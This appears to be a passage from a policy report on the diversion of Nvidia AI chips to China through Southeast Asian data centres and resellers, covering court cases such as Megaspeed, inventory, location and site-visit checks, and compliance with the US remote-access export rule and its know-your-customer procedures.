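In another case the seller's checks worked. According to The Washington Times (2026), prosecutors allege that a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a California hardware supplier in October 2023 and certified that they were not going to China. He paid more than $20 million, but the sale stopped when a further review could not verify the end user in Thailand. The supplier had already noticed something odd in an email discussion of the compliance review. The US Department of Justice says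 the man asked it to add two people, one of whom ran a company based in China, and nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in.

The Texas case in the table below comes from California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*, which reports that the company received more than $50 million in transfers from China to pay for the chips. The Singapore figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

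| Case | Kind of firm | Alleged scale | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, United States | Insiders at a server maker, selling to a pass-through buyer | $2.5 billion of servers, of which $510 million explicitly traced to China | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | Small company buying with Chinese money | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Guilty plea |
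| Janford Realtor, Florida | Shell buyer | 400 older A100 chips | Charged, November 2025 |
| Thai orders, California | Buyer claiming to represent a foreign company | 750 servers for about $170 million, never delivered | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Aperia, Singapore | Reseller | 917 servers in 41 sales | Five people and six companies charged |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Neocloud | Up to 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Under investigation, no charges announced |

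Epoch lists twelve alleged diversions, none by a hyperscaler. This fits Oracle's claim that nobody could divert worrying quantities of chips from the large American clouds without getting caught. But the number of known cases depends on where investigators look as well as on how much smuggling there is. If they had a 50 per cent chance of discovering a reseller's scheme and a 10 per cent chance of discovering one inside a hyperscaler, ten known reseller cases and two known hyperscaler cases would each imply about twenty schemes.

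The absence of known thefts from hyperscalers is decent evidence against widespread diversion by them, but weak evidence about any one of their sites. If each theft had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, five separate thefts would all stay hidden 59 per cent of the time, so the clean record hardly rules out a few. Thirty would all stay hidden only 4 per cent of the time.

Cases also become public late. Epoch notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the pass-through buyer and the indictment that made the matter public. An assessor in 2025 could have searched the court records and found nothing about the case.

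### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, founded in 2023, is the largest case involving a company that runs data centres. According to reporting quoted by Epoch, it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, unaccounted for. Some of those chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site outside the count, and Epoch's model allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

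According to Legal 500, Commerce had been investigating for months when its agents asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June they inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Singapore suspects servers that exporters had declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Malaysia is checking whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, re-exported chips without the permit that Malaysian law has required since July 2025.

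Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to count all its chips and assess its compliance. It has not said how many chips it owns. An independent count would help settle the matter if the law firm starts from the import records and publishes the result.

Nvidia's account of chip smuggling has changed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Quartz, and argued that the machines were too heavy to hide. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes him as saying, about Megaspeed, that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips in use. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges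 chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*.

Huang blamed a complicated supply chain and attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". He also told senators that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed after someone had blocked inspections of some shipments, a detail missing from the government's statement. A blocked inspection is one of the clearest warning signs an exporter can get. Huang's earlier assurance covered only counting the chips in use, which is different from accounting for every chip sold.

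On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List along with six companies it linked to Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which had lent money to Speedmatrix, with Speedmatrix's entire business pledged as collateral. Alibaba calls the listing an error and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would do little because Commerce left out a provision extending it to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial. This objection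 to McGuire's argument seems right for the newest chips.

### Matching the order to the building

The easiest check is to compare the order with what the building can support before anything ships. Chips need power, cooling and a floor strong enough to hold them. Suppose the Malaysian data-centre company orders 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each is rated at 1,000 watts, so the chips alone need 10 megawatts. If processors, networking and cooling add half as much again, the site needs about 15 megawatts. A company with a 6-megawatt lease cannot run them all, so the exporter should ask where the rest are going.

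This check requires only a lease, a grid connection agreement and an hour or two of an engineer's time. It works well against shell buyers, which often have no suitable building. It would also have raised questions about Supermicro's customer.

After delivery, power use is a much less precise guide. The same 15 megawatts would run about 14,300 H100s, rated at 700 watts each, so meter readings cannot show which chips are installed. Chips also do not always run at their rated power. If 500 of the 10,000 disappeared, the site's draw would fall by 5 per cent, which could also happen in an ordinary quiet week. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that months may pass between a chip's import and its installation, and concludes that reliable verification needs physical audits or some way of tracking individual processors.

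Malaysia nevertheless intends to collect this kind of information by law. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use, the number of AI chips they import, their locations, and the operators and hyperscalers behind them. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, he limits the declarations to chips under American export controls. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Johari has not said whether operators will have to list models and serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without such requirements, officials would know how many chips should be in the country but would have trouble finding out which ones had left.

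Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use. The charge is mainly meant to free up grid capacity, but it would make keeping an empty data hall to justify importing chips expensive.

In the meantime, the government is short of information. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Johari said on 18 November he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports. He asked for shipping manifests before he would act, saying "We cannot simply accuse." Twelve days later, a Taiwanese manufacturer traced a rack in Shanghai to a Malaysian buyer.

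### Counting by serial number

That rack was a GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's most powerful products. It holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. A Chinese company had offered it as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filings included the serial number. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Bloomberg journalists entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte Technology in Taiwan had made the rack.

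Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. On 30 November it confirmed that it had legally shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample unit in late 2025. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had the required export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations. The company has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplies if it confirms a breach. The data centre has ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but nobody has established how the rack got there.

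A serial number can link a machine found in the wrong place to the last company that should have had it. But the discovery in Shanghai depended on a lender's paperwork and came about a year after the sale. An inventory can reveal a loss sooner if someone compares it with the exporter's shipping records. The inventory should start from the exporter's list, because a list the provider draws up will match whatever the provider has.

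The inventory should list the serial numbers of both the chips and the servers, with the building, room and rack of each. It also needs the repair history, because workers often replace failed parts. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have required an inventory every six months. A well-run operator can produce one from its management software in about a day, so a provider that needs several weeks probably does not have one. The main weakness of an inventory is that it is only a document, so somebody still has to look at the machines.

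### Visiting the site

A visitor can check that a machine exists, has the right serial number and is running, but a single visit at installation shows only where the chips were that day. Nvidia inspects some large installations itself. One order, of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit, yet Epoch still counts those chips as smuggled.

Later visits work better at short notice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a bill before Congress calls for "periodic" inspections, which an operator might anticipate. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors already make short-notice visits for the same reason.

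Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of counting them all. Suppose the exporter's records list 1,250 servers and 5 per cent are missing. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and checks those machines has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs to check roughly 270 for the same chance. Two people could check 60 servers in a day. The inspector has to choose the serial numbers on site, from the exporter's list.

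The shortage of inspectors is a bigger problem. BIS has few people to send abroad and generally needs the host government's cooperation, as it had at Megaspeed. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating. If one officer needed a week per site, including travel and the report, visiting each operating site once would take more than a year, leaving no time for Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. Enforcement after a visit is also slow. BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and listed it 17 months later, and Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. An assessor should not treat the absence of a BIS complaint as a sign that BIS has checked.

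Employees could provide some of the missing information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House has not yet passed the bill.

Private oversight is another option. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) proposes making independent overseers a regular part of large chip deployments. Its main example is a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, which runs under checks derived from its BIS export licence. Alvarez & Marsal discloses that it is the Commerce-approved security consultant there, so it stands to benefit from the proposal. It also concedes that KAUST had unusual advantages, including a commitment from the head of state, years to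 plan and individually negotiated licence conditions. A small operator in Johor would have none of these, and an overseer it pays might be reluctant to report its violations. The exporter or the government should at least choose the overseer and receive its reports directly.

### Resale, repair and disposal

Chips leave data centres for legitimate reasons, such as repair or replacement by a newer model, so an assessor has to track the chips that leave as well as count those that remain. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A provider retiring old servers may therefore get offers well above their ordinary second-hand value, and such an offer is a warning sign.

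The remedy is mostly contractual. The provider can agree to get the exporter's consent before any sale, to sell only to buyers who pass the same ownership checks, and to keep certificates for anything it destroys. The manufacturer can confirm that it received each failed part sent for repair. These conditions reduce the provider's resale income somewhat and add a little administrative work. They catch careless disposal and make a false record easier to expose, but a dishonest provider can still lie about multiple sales.

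Debt and eviction need particular attention because either can force many chips to move at once. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* reports that Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February, and that DayOne, which leases 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, told its lenders it would end the relationship within 90 days. On the assumptions above, 18 megawatts could run about 12,000 B200s. DayOne has good reasons to withdraw, but any chips in the building will have to go somewhere, and a lender such as Apex may have a claim on them. An agreement made in advance with the landlord and lenders should bar anyone from moving the servers without telling the exporter and BIS.

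### Locating a chip by its response time

A remote check can fill the gaps between visits. A computer at a known place, which acts as the verifier, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the verifier measures the time. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip cannot be farther away than

d = c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Dividing by two allows for the journey in each direction.

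Suppose a verifier in Singapore gets the signed reply from a server in Johor 4 milliseconds after sending its request. Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the server is at most 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the server can't be in Hainan or on the mainland beyond it. The true distance is probably much shorter than 600 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight.

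A fast reply can prove that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 9,000 kilometres, which is too wide a range to be useful. The method therefore needs verifiers within a few hundred kilometres of each site. It also depends on keeping the key secret. A chip that is switched off will not answer, so a missing reply calls for a visit. Even a perfect result doesn't show who is using the chip.

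Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, released for general use in May (NVIDIA, 2026), does part of this. Operators who want to monitor large numbers of chips install a small program on their servers that reports their condition and location to a service Nvidia runs. The software is free, and its code is public. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that it cannot switch a chip off and judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling because it was voluntary.

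Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers. It reportedly first required new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol, and on 30 November 2026 extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has given no start date and has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. The software works with the H100's generation and later, but only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and properly configured, so an assessor should rely more on visits for H100 sites.

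Huang presented the software to senators as one of several new measures, along with a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. But KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes him as testifying that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The requirement does not cover hyperscalers, so an assessor who wants the same evidence from Microsoft or Oracle will have to ask for it.

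Congress may make some form of tracking mandatory through the Chip Security Act. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, Commerce would have a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a signal-based location check or on-site audits. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

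The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for locating chips whose owners cooperate.

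Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to put the act in the same defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act. If the bill passes with the one-year deadline intact, the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027. Until then, an exporter can make location checks a condition of sale, as Nvidia has begun to do.

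## Checking who uses the computing power

A chip can pass every inventory and location check while a company in Shenzhen uses it over the internet, so an assessor also has to examine the provider's customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access, which added § 744.24 to the EAR, now gives exporters a legal reason to do the same.

### The control on remote access

An exporter needs a licence under § 744.24 if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in D:5, including Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Venezuela. A Gulf provider that checks only for Chinese customers could therefore miss other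 restricted customers, such as a bank headquartered in Baghdad.

§ 744.24 covers data centres in any country outside the United States, whatever the operator's nationality. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence under the five-country exemption, but WilmerHale notes that the section has no exception for data centres run by American-headquartered companies. If Microsoft planned to rent a Chinese company computing power above the threshold in Johor, its chip supplier would need a licence, as it would if the operator were Malaysian. BIS decides applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions unless it provides otherwise.

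Unlike most local firms, a hyperscaler could move a Chinese customer from Johor to Virginia and keep serving it. National Law Review points out that § 744.24 does not cover renting out chips in an American data centre, because they have not left the country. An operator with no American site would have to drop the customer or apply for a licence. If a hyperscaler reports that it no longer serves Chinese companies in Southeast Asia, an assessor should ask whether it now serves them from the United States.

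### The threshold in chips

The threshold is low by the standards of the industry, and newer chips reach it in smaller numbers.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most a restricted company can use without crossing 12 million | Number that crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

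The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia now also sells the more powerful Vera Rubin, which should need fewer chips still.

On the earlier assumption of 1,500 watts for each B200 and its supporting equipment, 334 of them need about half a megawatt. BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, which could hold about twenty times as many. An exporter that looked closely only at sites of that size would miss many smaller ones that can exceed the threshold.

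The old low-volume allowance of 26.9 million TPP was more than twice as large, but it limited what one buyer could import in a year without a licence, whoever its customers were. Under § 744.24, a provider with 100,000 H100s and no restricted customers needs no licence, while a provider with 800 needs one if it rents them all to a Chinese company. Comparing the two figures therefore reveals little about whether the overall system has become stricter.

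TPP measures speed rather than the amount of work done, so on its face the threshold ignores how long a customer rents. A Chinese company could use 700 H100s for a year, or 6.1 million chip-hours, without crossing it. Another that rented 800 for a weekend would cross it despite using only 38,400 chip-hours. The year-long rental would be far more useful for training a large model.

It is less clear whether a provider has to add up the access of all its restricted customers. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests that ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Katten recommends tracking the total for each customer group, in which case none of the ten would come close to the threshold. Adding up all restricted customers' access is the safer method until BIS clarifies this.

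### Linked data centres

A provider cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's capacity between linked data centres. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes data centres as linked if a digital connection lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a Chinese company rents from one operator in three cities:

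| Site | Rented hardware | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | 350 H100s | 5.5 million |
| Jakarta | 100 B200s | 3.6 million |
| Bangkok | 1 GB300 NVL72 rack | 3.9 million |
| All three | | 13.0 million |

Each site is below half the threshold. If the three sites are linked, their total exceeds it, and the customer would have to give up 66 of the H100s to get back under. If they are separate, the operator needs no licence for this customer.

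An ordinary internet connection between the sites is presumably not enough for them to count as linked. An engineer can get a good idea of whether they are linked by checking whether one scheduling system assigns jobs to all three and whether the customer's data is copied between them. Hyperscalers commonly build data centres to work together in this way, so they may find it harder than a small operator with three unconnected halls to argue that their sites are separate. The operator could also link the three sites later by installing software that pools them, which could put it over the threshold without any new chips or customers.

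### Customers who act for someone else

The control also covers some customers that are not restricted companies themselves. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's preamble extends it to customers that train AI models for a company from a D:5 country, take part in training them, or provide models to such a company. A Singapore start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen would be a clear example.

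Suppose a start-up trains a model for its own use and a year later licenses it to a bank in Beijing. The phrase "providing SI models to a D:5 company" seems to cover this, but it is unclear whether all the start-up's computing power then counts towards the threshold or only the part that serves the bank. A provider should at least ask such customers to report any deal of this kind before they agree to it.

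### Changes after delivery

A provider's customers change much more often than its chips do. BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, so a provider may need a licence for a new customer long after the chips arrive. Suppliers that ship without a licence now have to warn the recipient about this. An assessor can ask to see the warning for any delivery since 19 November, and so also check whether the supplier is following the rule.

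Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, so the legal position of an operator that misses the deadline is uncertain. Even so, an operator that expects to buy more chips has a strong commercial reason to avoid restrictions on future exports.

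### The recommender exception

Companies such as TikTok use AI chips to choose which videos each person sees. BIS exempts computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, but the exporter must report the arrangement. The exception does not cover any system that generates new text, images, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations.

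The rule is inconsistent about how long the exception lasts. Katten notes that the preamble elsewhere gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days, after which they need a licence. Until BIS corrects this, a provider that relies on the exception should get written confirmation. It also has to make sure the customer does nothing else with the chips, since the same H100s that rank videos can train a language model.

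### When a provider withholds information

BIS expects exporters to obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers and to be able to produce it. Missing information raises a red flag, and until the exporter resolves it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use, so in effect the exporter has to prove that the customers are acceptable.

This creates a problem for honest providers whose contracts promise confidentiality. A Malaysian operator might have no Chinese customers and still be unable to name the customers it does have. In new contracts, it can ask customers to let it share their identity and ownership with chip suppliers and BIS. For existing contracts, an outside auditor could check the customer list and certify the total for restricted companies, though BIS might not accept the certificate as sufficient.

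### Who has rented to Chinese companies

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would get about 24 per cent of China's total computing capacity remotely from data centres abroad. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* adds that about three-quarters of this remote capacity is in Southeast Asia. Both hyperscalers and regional firms have supplied it, but there is little public evidence about individual contracts.

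Reuters found one of the best-documented cases in Chinese tender documents in 2024, and the Wall Street Journal described another, an Indonesian case, in 2025.

| Provider | Customer | Reported | Size | Legal position then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, through an intermediary | Shenzhen University | August 2024 | A cloud account for about $28,000, with access to A100s and H100s | Apparently lawful |
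| Oracle, Google and other clouds | ByteDance | January 2025 | Called a "top customer"; no chip numbers | Apparently lawful |
| Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company | INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | November 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta | Apparently lawful, but see below |
| Unnamed data centres in Asia | Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer | 2026 | Not disclosed | American officials' allegation |

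The two cases differ greatly in size. At an assumed $4 per hour for each H100, the university's money would have rented an eight-chip server for about five weeks. The chips in Jakarta fill 32 racks and have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the new threshold.

ByteDance probably rented far more than either, but the only source for its use of Oracle and Google is a remark by Dylan Patel on ChinaTalk. Patel also thought that some of the capacity Microsoft and Oracle were adding in Malaysia was "probably for ByteDance and other clients", and that ByteDance had arranged a lot of the country's capacity directly. Without contract sizes, no one can say whether hyperscalers or regional firms have supplied more, but the record does not support the idea that only regional firms serve Chinese customers.

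Some reports of Chinese companies using advanced chips do not show how the companies got them. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The companies could have rented the chips, bought smuggled ones or done both.

### Whether the earlier rentals were lawful

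Most companies had good reason to think these rentals were legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS reaffirmed its 2009 position on cloud services in 2014, and concludes that American export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access before the new rule. In August 2026, three months before the rule appeared, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described officials as mapping how Chinese firms "legally" rented chips overseas.

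BIS had issued one warning, a May 2025 policy statement described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It covered the supply of chips to cloud providers that train AI models for companies from China or other D:5 countries. BIS called this a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which was a reason to make further checks, but it did not ban the supply.

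BIS claims that its 2023 controls already covered rentals where a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half the computing power. It wants companies that violated the controls to disclose this voluntarily. If INF Tech used most of the Jakarta site's computing power, the original export could be unlawful under BIS's reading.

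The 50 per cent test is much harder on small providers than large ones. If ByteDance rented 5,000 H100s in a hyperscaler's 50,000-chip data centre, it would use only a tenth of the site, but the same contract would fill a small operator's whole building. An assessor reviewing contracts from before November 2026 should ask how many chips each restricted customer rented at each site and what share of the site that was. A provider that rented to Chinese companies openly and kept good records is a better prospect than one that served them under other names, even if both contracts now raise the same legal question.

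### The scramble since November

On 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some Chinese companies, expecting the change, had asked data-centre operators about reserving capacity, and that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. Large contracts from those weeks deserve a close look. The 90-day transition covers data centres that were already providing the service, so a reservation not yet in use may not qualify.

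Nvidia and its resellers have since become stricter than the law. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia decided to stop selling to buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* reports that sellers then went further and told neoclouds they could not buy chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers.

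These policies make open sales to Chinese companies very costly, so they make disguised sales more tempting. Leon reports that the rental price of B300s fell by about 7 per cent in a month as Asian operators looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. An operator with empty racks and loan payments due may not look closely at a new Singapore company that wants the same number of chips as the Chinese tenant that just left.

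### A know-your-customer procedure

Suppose the operator in Johor already rents 200 H100s to a Chinese games company. A start-up in Singapore now asks for 600 H100s for a year, which would cost about $16 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The games company's chips total 3.2 million TPP, and the start-up's would total 9.5 million. Together they would exceed the threshold, so the operator needs to find out whether the start-up is restricted or works for a restricted company.

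To verify the start-up's identity, the operator gets its registration from the official register and confirms that the person signing has authority to do so. It screens the company, its directors and its addresses against the Entity List and sanctions lists, including alternative spellings like those Amazon's software missed. Someone outside the sales team should do these checks, since sales staff arranged the orders behind Microsoft's Russian violations.

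The operator traces the start-up's shares to the ultimate parent and checks for control by other means, as it would expect an assessor to do when judging the operator. Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS wants these checks to catch restructurings and spin-offs meant to evade the rule. The operator should therefore ask whether the start-up, its founders or its staff recently belonged to a Chinese group.

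The name on the bank account that pays should match the customer's. If the start-up has raised only $2 million, the operator needs to know who is paying the other $14 million. Money from an unrelated company, or from a Chinese investor not listed in the ownership documents, is a reason to stop until the start-up explains it.

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who ultimately benefits from the computing. The start-up should state in writing whose models it will train and who will receive them. A false answer gives the operator grounds to end the contract and helps show that the operator did not know about a prohibited use.

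**Resale.** If the start-up plans to resell its computing time, the operator needs to know who buys it. The simplest approach is to count all 600 chips as restricted until the start-up names its customers and shows that it has checked them. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit restricted use and resale and give the provider the right to audit, suspend and terminate. The operator should require the same terms in the start-up's contracts with its customers.

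The operator keeps a running total of the TPP it has reserved for restricted customers across all linked sites. It should count each customer's maximum possible use, not its average use. It should also check whether one customer is splitting its use across several accounts, because twenty accounts with 40 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. The usual signs are shared payment details, phone numbers or staff.

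The operator repeats the ownership and payment checks when a customer renews or asks for more chips, and when its shareholders or payer change. Quarterly checks would make sense for customers with more than about 75 H100s, a tenth of the threshold.

A provider can easily copy a written procedure from a law firm's website, so an assessor has to test whether the provider follows it. One test is to pick ten customers from the billing records, ask for the file on each, and check that the ownership documents date from before the service began. The assessor can also ask about the last customer the provider refused. A busy provider that has never refused anyone has either happened to get no unsuitable applicants or screened them poorly.

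Hyperscalers and regional firms would carry out these steps differently, but the threshold makes the work manageable for both. A contract for 758 H100s goes through salespeople and usually lawyers, so even Google could check each one by hand. Google would have more trouble spotting many small accounts that belong together, which automated systems can do better than staff. A regional operator with twelve tenants can reasonably be expected to know all of them.

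### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to collect details such as addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, certify their procedures to the Commerce Department every year, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

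The proposal rested on two executive orders. The first, which President Trump signed in January 2021, covered identifying foreign cloud customers. The second, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, was the basis for the reports on AI training. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the Biden order, but the 2021 order stayed in place.

The proposal would have covered data centres inside the United States, mainly to let the government know who their customers were. It set no limit on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent. Because § 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, an American provider has a weaker export-control reason to check a Chinese customer renting chips in Virginia than one renting them in Johor, although the EAR's restrictions on military and weapons uses still matter. An assessor should find out whether the provider applies the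 same procedure everywhere, because a company that checks customers carefully only where the law requires it may become less careful once its chips have arrived.

### What the workload can show

A provider may be able to check some of a customer's statements against what its machines are doing. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that billing records and basic hardware data would probably be enough to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Such data could show that a customer who promised to run a small chatbot has kept 600 chips busy on one job for two months. It could also show regular log-ins from China, although a customer can hide those by connecting through another country. A few log-ins from China may just come from an employee on a business trip.

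A provider cannot tell whom the work is for from electricity use and network traffic, because a model for a Singapore bank and a model for a Shenzhen carmaker produce much the same patterns. To tell them apart, the provider would have to read the customer's code and data. Most customers would reasonably refuse, because their models and training data may be their most valuable property. Many also encrypt them, and a bare-metal provider often can't see inside the machine.

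This limit matters most for the recommender exception, which depends on what the customer does with the chips. A provider could ask the customer to let an independent specialist inspect the system under a confidentiality agreement. It could also keep the recommender's chips on a separate network, so that using them for another job would require a visible change. For most other customers, documents about ownership, payment and resale are better evidence than the workload, and checking them intrudes less on the customer's privacy.

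Providers may hesitate to report a customer they only suspect, since they could be breaking a promise of confidentiality on weak evidence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This could help providers that want to report misuse, but it would do nothing about those that avoid looking for it.

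### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and lawyers disagree about how far that power extends to renting out computing power. WilmerHale reads the new rule as an attempt to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, in addition to the export of chips, and contrasts this with BIS's earlier advice that cloud services fell outside the EAR. The firm also notes that BIS had supported new legislation on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the power.

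BIS's position is strongest when chips are about to ship. Export rules have long required licences for some goods because of what the buyer will do with them, and § 744.24 applies that approach to data centres. BIS's position is weaker when the chips are already installed and the operator signs up a new customer. The chips stay in place with the same operator, so BIS has to rely on its definition of a transfer, which includes a change of end use. BIS's support for a new law does not prove that it lacked the power, since an agency can reasonably ask Congress to remove a doubt.

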